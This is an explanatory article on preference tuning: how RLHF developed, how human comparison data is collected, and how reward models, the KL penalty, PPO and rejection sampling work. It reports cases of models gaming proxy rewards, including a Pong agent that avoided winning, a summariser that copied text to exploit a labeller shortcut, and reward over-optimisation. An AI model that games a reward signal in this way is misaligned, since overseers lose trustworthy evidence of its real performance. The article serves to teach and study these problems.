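# Preference tuning: how human comparisons became the default way to align foundation models, and what they gained in helpfulness and safety

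## What is preference tuning?

Preference tuning trains an AI model on people's judgments about which of two outputs is better. From 2022 it was the standard way to turn a large language model, a program that has learned to predict text, into an assistant that answers questions and refuses dangerous requests. People read two answers to the same request and pick one, many thousands of times, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they pick, so nobody has to write down what a good answer is.

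Developers start with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text, mostly on pages from the internet. Post-training is everything they then do to make the model useful and well behaved, and preference tuning is one part of it.

### Why a base model is not yet an assistant

A base model continues text. If the text is a question, a plausible continuation could be an answer, a second question, or a forum reply complaining about the question. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls the training objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

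One of their examples shows the gap. The prompt explained that serendipity means events turning out happily by chance, and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3, then OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model, produced "Serendipity is the ability to see something good in something bad", followed by the instruction to use the word in a sentence. It then produced two more definitions, each followed by the same instruction, as if continuing a vocabulary worksheet. InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback, restated the definition, which the prompt hadn't requested, and then wrote a sentence about a woman called Lori who moves to a new city and stumbles on a marketing job she loves. The researchers chose the prompt from a small set to show a range of tasks, but they did not choose among the outputs.

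The same mechanism makes a base model unsafe. Web text contains insults, falsehoods and advice on committing crimes, and next-token training rewards the likely continuation whether or not it is true or decent. Given a question about stealing from a grocery store, GPT-3 returned a list of further questions, including how to get away with murder. The list would not help someone steal, but it was not a refusal either.

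Some of the missing behaviour is already in the base model, and the right prompt can bring it out. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations was enough to make base models at Anthropic, another AI company, respond in the manner of an assistant. None of the conversations showed anyone refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. The researchers still expected prompting to have limits. For example, a model imitating a helpful character may falsely imply that it can book a flight, because the character would say so.

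The next simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write example answers and the model learns to imitate them. It works, and recipes for training assistants still begin with it. But someone who can write a good answer has to produce each example, and the examples don't show the model what to avoid.

### Recognising what one cannot write or define

Preference tuning relies on people's ability to tell which of two answers is better. They can often do this even when they could not have written either answer or defined "better" in general. For example, someone who could not write a good poem, or say what makes a poem good, may still find it easy to choose between two.

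The modern form of the idea comes from research on robots and video games. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, which suits tasks with an obvious reward, such as the score in a game. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, studied tasks that lack one. It is unclear, for example, what formula would reward a robot for scrambling an egg, and a robot trained on a rough formula may earn the reward without doing the task as intended. Demonstrating the task does not work either if the robot has many joints and a body unlike ours, but a person watching the robot can still recognise a good attempt.

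In their set-up, a program controlled a simulated robot or played an Atari game. From time to time, a person watched two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marked one as better, the two as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare. The method already included a learned reward model, a second neural network that used these choices to predict a reward, with higher totals for the clips people preferred. The program then trained on the predicted reward by ordinary reinforcement learning while new comparisons kept arriving.

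Training used few comparisons. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons per task nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward. The seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results. Contractors were given a task description of a sentence or two and spent three to five seconds on a typical comparison, so each task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. People judged less than 1% of what the program did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage and that the computing cost about $25.

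In the best-known result, a simulated robot learned to backflip and land upright repeatedly from 900 comparisons, made in under an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a post about the same work, reports that the team also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand, and that the robot trained with it succeeded but looked "a lot less elegant". This is more a demonstration than a measurement, because the researchers both made the backflip comparisons and judged the elegance themselves.

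In the game Qbert, the program never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. Judging behavior is easier than demonstrating it only if the judge can see what is going on. Training also sometimes failed on Pong when the team collected all the comparisons at the start, using simulated judges that always preferred the higher-scoring clip. The reward model had learned only part of the goal, so the program avoided losing points but never tried to win any, and rallies went on forever.

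Christiano and colleagues used comparisons rather than numerical scores because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily. On the robotics tasks, a reward model that learned from comparisons also worked much better than one that learned from scores, though on Atari neither was consistently better. Earlier work, which they cite, had also trained programs on human rankings, but they applied the approach to much more complex behaviour.

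### The three-step recipe

Researchers applied the method to summarising text in 2019 and 2020, and Ouyang and colleagues then extended it to the full range of requests that people made to OpenAI's models. Written answers replaced the clips, and the language model became the policy, which is reinforcement learning's term for the system being trained, seen as a rule for choosing what to do next. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a policy in classical reinforcement learning starts out random, whereas a language model starts with many abilities already in place. This difference is important, and the recipe for InstructGPT makes use of those abilities.

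1. Demonstrations. Labellers write good answers to a set of prompts, about 13,000 in this case (some from customers, some by the labellers), and the base model learns to imitate them. This is the SFT step.
2. Comparisons. The model writes several answers to the same prompt and labellers rank them. Any two of the ranked answers form a preference pair, that is, a prompt with one chosen and one rejected answer. A reward model learns from the pairs to give any answer a score. This step used about 33,000 prompts.
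3. Optimisation. The policy answers some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores what it writes, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody labels anything at this stage.

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is efficient because the reward model can score as many answers as training requires, without labellers having to judge each one. But the reward model is only a proxy for their judgment, with the same weakness that led to the endless rallies in Pong, so the third step penalizes the policy for moving too far from where it started. Developers can repeat the second and third steps, collecting new comparisons on the improved model, although most of the comparisons for InstructGPT came from models that had been through only the first step.

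Askell and colleagues tested whether learning from comparisons improves on imitation, before any reinforcement learning. They trained some models to imitate good examples and others to tell good examples from bad, then compared how accurately they judged text. On tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as summarising, the models that learned from rankings did much better, and their lead often grew with model size. On pass-or-fail tasks, such as judging whether code passes its tests, the two approaches performed about the same. This evidence is indirect, because a model that judges text accurately may not write it well, but it suggests that comparisons are worth the extra effort mainly when quality is a matter of degree.

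### Better in what respect?

Labellers need a standard for deciding which answer is better. The usual one comes from Askell and colleagues, who define an AI system as aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, as concisely as it can, and asks for details it lacks. It may also redirect a request that rests on a misunderstanding. An honest assistant is accurate, truthful about its own abilities, and calibrated, so 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence should be true. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory language, refuses to aid dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences.

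The researchers chose these words because they are simple and memorable and seemed to capture most of what people want, but don't claim that they are rigorous. On their account, honesty reduces to the other two criteria, but they keep it because it deserves separate attention. They also considered a fourth criterion, "handleable", for a system that accepts feedback and carries out instructions as the person meant them. All the criteria are partly subjective, and what counts as harm varies between people and cultures, so the researchers leave responsibility for the definition with whoever deploys the system.

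The criteria also conflict. Helping one person build a bomb harms others, and an honest remark can hurt the person who asked for it. Someone has to decide which criterion takes priority, and in preference tuning that decision reaches the model through the instructions to labellers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. GPT-3 had rambled in response to the shoplifting question, but InstructGPT answered it with a paragraph of practical tips. Preference tuning had made the model better at doing what people asked, which was what the labellers had rewarded. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than to any broader notion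 of human values.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, addressed harmlessness more directly. They adopted the three-part standard as a "pragmatic" definition of an aligned assistant, and thought their techniques had only begun to address honesty.

### Two terms with more than one meaning

"Preference tuning" has a broad and a narrow sense. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses it for every method that trains on comparisons, including RLHF. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) also uses the broad sense, treating preference tuning as a phase of training and RLHF as one way to carry it out. Lambert's lecture slides likewise treat "Preference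 tuning / RLHF" as a single stage. Other authors use the term mainly for the direct methods that spread later, especially direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The broad sense is more useful because RLHF and DPO learn from the same kind of data and depend on the same human judgments, even if they use them differently.

The term "reward" is more confusing because rewards can come from different sources. In RLHF, the reward is a score from a model trained on human comparisons, but reinforcement learning can also use other rewards. A verifiable reward comes from checking, for instance, whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the simplest kind as +1 or −1 from an automatic verifier. A rubric reward comes from a model that grades an answer against written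 criteria. With AI feedback, a model supplies the preferences or scores instead of a human labeller, so the training may look exactly like RLHF even though no person compares the answers.

RLHF has always used a reward, so calling "reward-based methods" the successors to preference tuning, as people sometimes do, makes sense only if the phrase means reinforcement learning on rewards that do not come from human comparisons. Developers can also combine both sources of reward. According to Lambert's account of the recipe, the last training stage of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, combined verifiable rewards on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences.

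## How are human preference datasets made?

In preference tuning, a model learns from a dataset of comparisons between answers. The team that builds the dataset has to decide where the prompts come from, which models write the answers, who judges them and what to tell the judges. In *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of how developers build such data, Song (2026) argues that when preference tuning goes wrong, the cause is often the data rather than the training formula.

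### One comparison, from prompt to record

In an invented example, a labeller types a question into a chat window, asking how to get candle wax out of a wool rug, and receives two answers. Answer A is three sentences long: harden the wax with ice, scrape it off, then lift the rest with a warm iron through brown paper. Answer B is longer and friendlier. It has the same steps, plus a claim that 94% of wool rugs survive the treatment and a link to a cleaning guide.

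The two answers a labeller compares usually come from the model in training or from closely related models. A single model can answer the same prompt in different ways because it picks each word partly at random. In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) drew the two answers from different versions of Meta's model and varied the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. They wanted variety because a labeller can choose only between the answers shown, and a choice between two nearly identical answers reveals little about what the labeller prefers.

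Suppose the labeller then reads in the instructions that the model cannot look anything up and often makes up links and statistics. The labeller clicks the link, finds that it is dead, and prefers answer A.

Next, our labeller rates the strength of the preference and clicks "slightly better". Llama 2's labellers had four options: significantly better, better, slightly better, and negligibly better or unsure. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook on RLHF, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no middle, which forces a choice.

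The training file usually keeps only the prompt, the text of answer A marked as chosen, and the text of answer B marked as rejected. It doesn't record that the dead link decided the choice. A model trained on this record alone could just as easily learn that people dislike statistics, long answers or a friendly tone, and only many other records can show which it was. The file often omits how strong the preference was, too. Anthropic's team threw out the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, whereas Meta's team kept the strengths and used them to train its reward models.

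"Chosen" also means only that annotators preferred an answer to one alternative. In 35% of Llama 2's safety comparisons, both answers were unsafe. Lambert points out that models can still learn from such pairs if the labels are good.

If the conversation continues, the chosen answer stays in it, the labeller writes another message, and two new answers appear. A typical conversation in Anthropic's data produced about four comparisons.

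### Three ways to collect them

The datasets behind InstructGPT, Anthropic's 2022 assistant and Llama 2 all consist of such records, but the three teams collected them differently.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic, 2022 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers | About 40 screened contractors | Mostly US crowdworkers, chosen for how well they wrote | Annotators who had passed four tests |
| Source of prompts | Mostly customers | The labellers | The labellers |
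| Task | Rank 4 to 9 answers | Pick one of two answers | Pick one of two answers |
| Size | 33,000 prompts | About 162,000 comparisons | 1,418,091 comparisons |

Ouyang and colleagues wanted labellers for InstructGPT who would notice harmful text and be sensitive to the preferences of different groups. Candidates flagged sensitive passages, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and looked for about 75% agreement. They could not legally hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech.

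Labellers wrote the first prompts for InstructGPT, because customers rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3. Once an early version of InstructGPT was available, its users supplied most of the prompts. The reward model's dataset had 26,584 prompts from customers and 6,623 from labellers. The team took at most 200 prompts from any one user and filtered out personal information. Nearly half the prompts asked for a piece of writing, such as a story, and about 96% were in English.

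Ranking several answers at once saves reading time, because a labeller reads the prompt once and produces many pairs. Four answers give six pairs, and nine give 36. But the pairs are not independent judgments, since a labeller who misreads the prompt may get many of them wrong. Misreading was a risk because the labellers had to guess what a stranger had meant, and they marked about 8% of the prompts as ambiguous.

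In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, workers held open-ended conversations with the model and judged its answers to their own prompts. A labeller who writes the prompt knows what it means, but may also reward the model for agreeing with them. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes the prompt should also judge the answers.

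Most of Anthropic's workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. About 20 of them had produced roughly 80% of the data when the researchers first reviewed it. The researchers read samples of the conversations and kept the workers who wrote well and varied their topics, expecting them to judge answers well too. They did not test the workers' judgment.

The data has two halves, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. For the first, workers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest answer. For the second, they did red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, and picked the more harmful answer, which training then treated as the worse one. Each conversation continued from the more harmful answer, so it tended to deteriorate turn by turn. This later made it harder to train a model that was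 both helpful and harmless.

Anthropic gathered the comparisons in three tranches, each with better models:

- The base set has 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. The answers came from a model that had learned to behave as if it always had Anthropic's assistant prompt in front of it.
- The next set has 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 red-teaming comparisons. Here the team used rejection sampling: the model wrote several answers, most often 16, and a reward model trained on the base set picked the best to show to workers.
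- The "online" set has 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no red-teaming. The answers came from models already trained with RLHF, which the team replaced about once a week for five weeks.

The team mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a large, varied dataset would serve as well as a smaller one with stricter checks. The main exception was honesty. In its written guidance, the team told workers that lying isn't helpful and called a made-up price for a flight from Dallas to Atlanta a "terrible response". Workers still often preferred answers with dead links, and many were less careful than the labeller in the invented example, who clicked on the link.

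Touvron and colleagues at Meta left less to annotators' intuition, writing separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. Detailed instructions for making a bomb could count as helpful and still be unsafe, and with separate guidelines annotators did not have to weigh one standard against the other. The safety guidelines told them to concentrate on adversarial prompts, and they also recorded whether each answer was safe. If an annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, the team excluded the comparison because they believed people would prefer the safer answer.

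To get the job, annotators had to pass tests of grammar, reading and writing, and then show that they agreed with Meta's researchers. In one test they graded and ranked answers to 31 questions and had to match the team on more than 26. The comparisons came in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as more annotators joined and became faster. The team asked for simple prompts at first and harder ones later.

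### How much do labellers agree?

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening did not visibly raise agreement. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time on a sample of about 320 comparisons. Guessing between two answers would give 50% agreement.

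These agreement rates can be used to make a rough estimate of how many training labels go against the majority. If all pairs are equally hard, and each labeller independently picks the more popular answer with probability *p*, two labellers agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 72.6% implies that *p* is about 0.84, so roughly one label in six goes against the majority. With agreement of 63%, about one label in four does.

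Some pairs are harder to judge than others. When Llama 2's annotators had marked one answer as significantly better, Meta's safety reward model scored that answer higher 94.3% of the time. When they had marked it as negligibly better or were unsure, the figure fell to 55.3%. Annotators also agreed with one another more often on clear-cut pairs. Much of the label noise is therefore in close calls, where a wrong label does less damage because the answers are about equally good.

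Disagreement between labellers limits how accurate a reward model can appear. If two labellers agree 72.6% of the time, and in the extreme case everyone agrees on some pairs and chooses at random on the rest, even a perfect predictor of the majority view would match an individual label only 72.6% of the time. If all pairs are equally hard, the ceiling is 84%. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues trained reached 72.4% on labellers whose judgments were in the training data and 69.6% on others. Those scores may be close to the best that anyone could get from such labels, even though they look mediocre.

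Random disagreement mainly slows learning. Labels that are wrong in opposite directions cancel out over many comparisons, so the solution is to collect more comparisons. However, Song reports that people often agree too little on complex reasoning and coding tasks, which limits the quality of the reward signal a model can learn from their labels.

Selecting labellers for high agreement can penalise those who produce some of the most useful conversations. Anthropic's team tried having workers review one another's conversations and found that workers who often raised difficult topics received lower agreement scores, because the answers were harder to tell apart. Labellers may also agree because they are all making the same mistake, in which case collecting more labels does not help.

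### When labellers take a shortcut

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI ran into this problem when they applied the method to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Labellers from the data company Scale AI saw four outputs at a time and picked the best.

In the easy tasks, the model had to continue a passage of fiction in a happier or more vividly descriptive style. Training on 5,000 labels was enough for people to prefer its happier continuations to the original model's 88% of the time, and its more descriptive ones 86% of the time.

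Summarising was harder. After 60,000 labels per task, the model had become what the researchers call a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, though it had learned to skip greetings and other preamble. Labellers preferred its summaries to the datasets' human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. But on both datasets they slightly preferred an even cruder summary, the first three sentences of the text, to the model's.

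The researchers did not share this preference. OpenAI's post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that they found the human-written summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message. They think the labellers wanted to work quickly. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is much faster than checking whether a paraphrase is true, so labellers could save time by picking the summary with copied sentences.

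Copying did make the summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the copying model's were accurate on Reddit and 29 on news. For a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, only 8 and 19 were accurate, because it paraphrased badly and mixed up names. So the labels did teach the model to be accurate, through copying, which was the easiest way the instructions allowed.

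Win rates would not have exposed any of this. The same pool of labellers supplied the training data and judged the finished model, so a model that exploited their shortcut was bound to score well. Ziegler and colleagues called this evaluation method "perilous" and published samples so that readers could judge for themselves. The agreement rates did hint at the problem. On four-way choices between Reddit summaries, where guessing would give 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the labellers only 46%.

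An accident in the same project showed how much information preference data contains about the worst answers as well as the best. Labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, and also changed the penalty for drifting from the original model in a way that kept the writing fluent. The model quickly learned to produce only explicit text, and the researchers were asleep and did not notice until training had finished.

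### Why the answers should come from the model in training

If the model that answered the question about the rug stops inventing links, comparisons that penalize invented links are of little further use for training it. Its new answers differ in other ways, perhaps in how accurately they describe the risk of scorching the wool, and the old comparisons may contain nothing about that. A reward model trained on them would then score the new answers without relevant data, and the policy would be trained on those scores.

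Developers therefore prefer on-policy data, meaning comparisons between answers generated by the model being trained or a closely related one. In reinforcement learning, the term strictly means data from the latest version of the policy. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use it more loosely, for answers from the current family of models.

Ziegler and colleagues tested whether it helps to keep collecting labels as the policy changes. In one version of the experiment, labellers judged only answers from the original GPT-2. In the other, they kept judging new answers from the changing policy, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times. With 60,000 labels in both cases, people preferred the summaries from the model trained with fresh data 64% of the time on Reddit and 65% on news (the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit). Fresh data made no difference on the style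 tasks, possibly because those tasks need so little learning. The researchers warn that results varied a good deal between training runs, and they could not afford to repeat the runs with human labels.

Collecting labels during training was also difficult. Answers had to go out to labellers and the labels had to come back within about half an hour, which left little time to catch bad labels, and a bug in any part of the system could stop the whole process. The team recommended working in batches instead, training the model on one batch of comparisons, then collecting the next batch from the improved model and repeating.

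For Llama 2, Meta gathered fresh comparisons before each new round of tuning. Touvron and colleagues write that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade if it never sees answers from the newest version of the model. The comparisons became less useful as the model improved. Over the 14 batches, annotators increasingly had to choose between two good answers, so they chose "negligibly better or unsure" much more often and "significantly better" less often.

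Meta's tests also suggest that comparisons transfer poorly between projects. A public reward model from OpenAssistant, a volunteer effort to build an open chat assistant, agreed with Meta's annotators on 53.8% of helpfulness comparisons, barely better than chance. Meta's own helpfulness model agreed with them on 63.2%. Meta's annotators also had different guidelines, so the gap does not come only from the change of model. Older data from other projects still has some use. Meta's team started with public datasets and kept them in the mixture because it saw no sign that they did harm.

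The case for on-policy data is plausible but weaker than its popularity suggests. Lambert thinks such data is particularly important but concedes that the need for it is "not well documented", and he points to the repeated rounds of training behind Llama 2 and early versions of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. The argument matters in practice because a company that accepts it cannot buy one dataset and reuse it indefinitely.

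### What the data costs and who can see it

The video-clip comparisons of 2017 were cheap, but collecting comparisons for a modern assistant costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, according to Lambert, who has bought such data. Annotators now have to read long answers, often on specialist subjects, and an intermediary company has to recruit and manage the annotators.

In Lambert's example, a smaller contract is worth about $500,000 and lasts six weeks. The buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions, including for difficult cases. Data then arrives weekly. The buyer expects to throw out more of the early batches, while both sides work out what they want, and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. If the buyer's training system isn't ready by then, the contract still continues, and people keep comparing answers from a model its developers don't trust.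 Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of data probably never reaches a finished model.

Data vendors have a limited supply of skilled people and prefer buyers with big budgets or famous names. Buyers must book work on mathematics or programming weeks ahead. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. Contracts often forbid buyers to publish the data they buy, which is one reason so little of it is public.

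Some preference data is public. Anthropic released its helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and OpenAI released comparisons of summaries. Volunteers wrote and ranked the conversations in OpenAssistant's dataset. In 2023, Touvron and colleagues found about 1.5 million public comparisons they could use, slightly more than Meta had collected for itself. But over a million of the public comparisons came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, rather than from labellers following instructions.

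The largest recent public datasets of human preferences are the HelpSteer series from the chipmaker Nvidia. HelpSteer2-Preference added comparisons to an earlier set of ratings, and HelpSteer3-Preference, from 2025, covers a wider range of tasks and languages. Meta published the Llama 2 models and a detailed account of the annotation, but not the 1.4 million comparisons. OpenAI published excerpts from its instructions to InstructGPT's labellers, but these were for the final evaluation, which had different priorities from the collection of training data.

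As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders therefore cannot fully trace a model's behaviour back to what its labellers saw and chose. Many teams new to RLHF avoid the expense of collecting human data by using labels from AI models or someone else's reward model.

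## How do reward models and reinforcement learning use the comparisons?

A reward model has to turn labellers' choices into scores for answers that no labeller has seen. Most reward models do this with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a score, *r*, and assumes that the chance of people preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

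P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

To build a reward model, developers usually take the SFT model and replace its final layer, which outputs probabilities for the next token, with one that outputs a single score. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computing and partly because training larger reward models could be unstable. Meta's team started the reward models for Llama 2 from versions of the chat model itself, because a reward model with less knowledge than the policy might give high scores to made-up facts it could not detect.

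Training then fits the scores to the labellers' choices by reducing a loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted them. For one pair, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose a reward model gives the short answer about candle wax a score of 1.2 and the answer with the dead link 0.2. The gap is 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeller prefers the short answer. The labeller did prefer it, so the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31 (with natural logarithms). If the labeller had chosen the other answer, the loss would have been 1.31. Either way, training raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the score of the rejected one, and it changes the scores more when the prediction was worse.

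The gap between the two answers' scores reflects how much labellers disagree. If 73% of labellers choose the short answer and 27% the long one, a gap of about 1 gives the lowest average loss. Close calls therefore get small gaps and clear cases large ones, even though each record shows only which answer was preferred. Meta's team also used its annotators' ratings of how strong each preference was, subtracting a margin from the gap before computing the loss. The margin was larger for stronger preferences, so an answer rated "significantly better" needed a larger gap to reach the same loss. The margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on clear-cut pairs.

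Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing, and a score on its own has no meaning. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that the answers labellers had written averaged zero.

InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt. A ranking of *K* answers gives *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting the answers in the training data and getting worse at predicting choices between new ones. This happened because each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass over shuffled pairs trains the model on it up to eight separate times. The team instead kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaged their losses. This stopped the overfitting and reduced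 the computation, because the model had to process each answer only once per pass.

The formula assumes that one number can sum up how good an answer is. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists reasons to doubt this: people's preferences change while they label, depend on context and framing, and reduce many qualities to one choice. Preferences can also be circular. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices.

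Still, the scores can predict choices well on familiar material. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared predicted probabilities with labellers' choices. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, and those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. The reward models did worse on unfamiliar material. In one test, a user asked for help understanding US presidential elections. One answer admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The other was fluent and detailed but contained errors, such as giving the total number of electors as 270 (there are 538, and 270 is a majority). The reward models scored the second answer much higher. Anthropic's researchers had written both answers, whereas the reward models had been trained only on answers written by models.

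### What the policy tries to maximise

Once the reward model is ready, its parameters stay fixed and the policy trains against it. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the policy's reward is:

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

The first term is the reward model's score. In the second, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, usually the SFT model. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting model. According to Lambert, a larger β keeps the policy closer to that model, while a smaller one gives it more freedom to increase the reward.

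Suppose the policy writes the short answer about candle wax, which scores 1.2, and β is 0.05. If the log of the probability ratio is 5, the policy is about 148 times as likely as the SFT model to write that answer. The penalty is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, which lowers the reward from 1.2 to 0.95. An answer that the policy has become less likely to write would get a small bonus instead. But the log ratio can't be negative when averaged over everything the policy writes. The KL penalty is named after this average, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

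Developers have chosen very different coefficients for the KL penalty. Meta used 0.01 for its smaller Llama 2 models and 0.005 for the larger ones. Anthropic used 0.001, and since the KL divergence was typically below 100, the penalty rarely exceeded 0.1. Its researchers thought the penalty might be "wholly unnecessary". InstructGPT's objective also had a third term, which mixed in ordinary text prediction to protect the model's other abilities.

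Standard RLHF is an unusually simple reinforcement learning problem. The prompt comes from a fixed list, the whole answer counts as one action, and the model receives a single score at the end. A robot's action, by contrast, changes what it faces next, and it may receive rewards along the way. RLHF's single score doesn't show which of several hundred tokens contributed to it, so the training algorithm has to infer this from many answers.

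### One PPO update

OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train InstructGPT, Anthropic used it to train its 2022 assistant, and Meta used it in the last stage of training Llama 2. PPO repeats one cycle many times.

The policy first generates answers to a batch of prompts, 512 of them for Llama 2. The reward model scores the answers, and the KL penalty is subtracted from the scores. Another network, the value function, estimates the reward at each point in an answer. If the estimate for the candle wax question was 0.60 and the answer's reward was 0.95, the answer did 0.35 better than estimated. PPO then makes the tokens in that answer a little more likely, and makes the tokens in answers that fell short a little less likely. Without the comparison to an estimate, a mediocre answer to an easy prompt could get more reinforcement than an excellent answer to a hard one.

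PPO also discourages large changes to the policy in a single update, because the scores are for answers written before the update and are a poor guide to a policy that has since changed a lot. It removes any incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion, which was 20% for Llama 2. This is separate from the KL penalty, which measures the total distance from the starting model. After the update, the policy writes new answers and the cycle repeats.

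PPO is demanding to run because it needs four networks: the policy, a frozen copy of its starting point, the reward model and the value function. Ouyang and colleagues started the value function as a copy of the reward model, which had already been trained to score answers. Meta ran 200 to 400 cycles for each model. Each cycle took about 330 seconds for the largest model, so its full run took 18 to 37 hours.

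### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling is a much simpler way to use a reward model, and Anthropic had used it to pick answers for its crowdworkers. The policy generates several answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The developer can show that answer to the user, which is usually called best-of-*n*, or fine-tune the policy to imitate it. This fine-tuning is ordinary supervised learning, so it needs no value function or clipping rule.

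Meta produced five successive RLHF versions of Llama 2's chat model, using only rejection sampling until the fourth and then applying PPO on top. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated the candidate answers for rejection sampling, and Meta trained the smaller models on those answers. Meta's team describes the difference between the methods as breadth versus depth. Rejection sampling draws many answers to each prompt from one fixed policy, while PPO draws a single answer per prompt from a policy that keeps changing.

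When Meta used rejection sampling, it trained the third version of its model only on the best answers from the second, and the model became worse at some things, such as writing rhyming lines in poems. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data fixed the problem.

Best-of-*n* is also limited because it can only pick from answers the current policy generates. It shifts the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and only 5.9 for 1,000, so larger shifts quickly require too much computation.

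### When the score rises and the answers get worse

A reward model overrates some answers and underrates others. Training selects the answers that score highest, whether because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. The more strongly training selects for high scores, the more overrating contributes to those scores. This is over-optimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

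*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works through a simple case in which the score equals true quality plus independent random noise. If quality and noise both follow bell curves and vary equally, half of any gain in score is real and half is noise. Errors like these mean that training improves the answers less than the scores suggest, but they don't make the answers worse.

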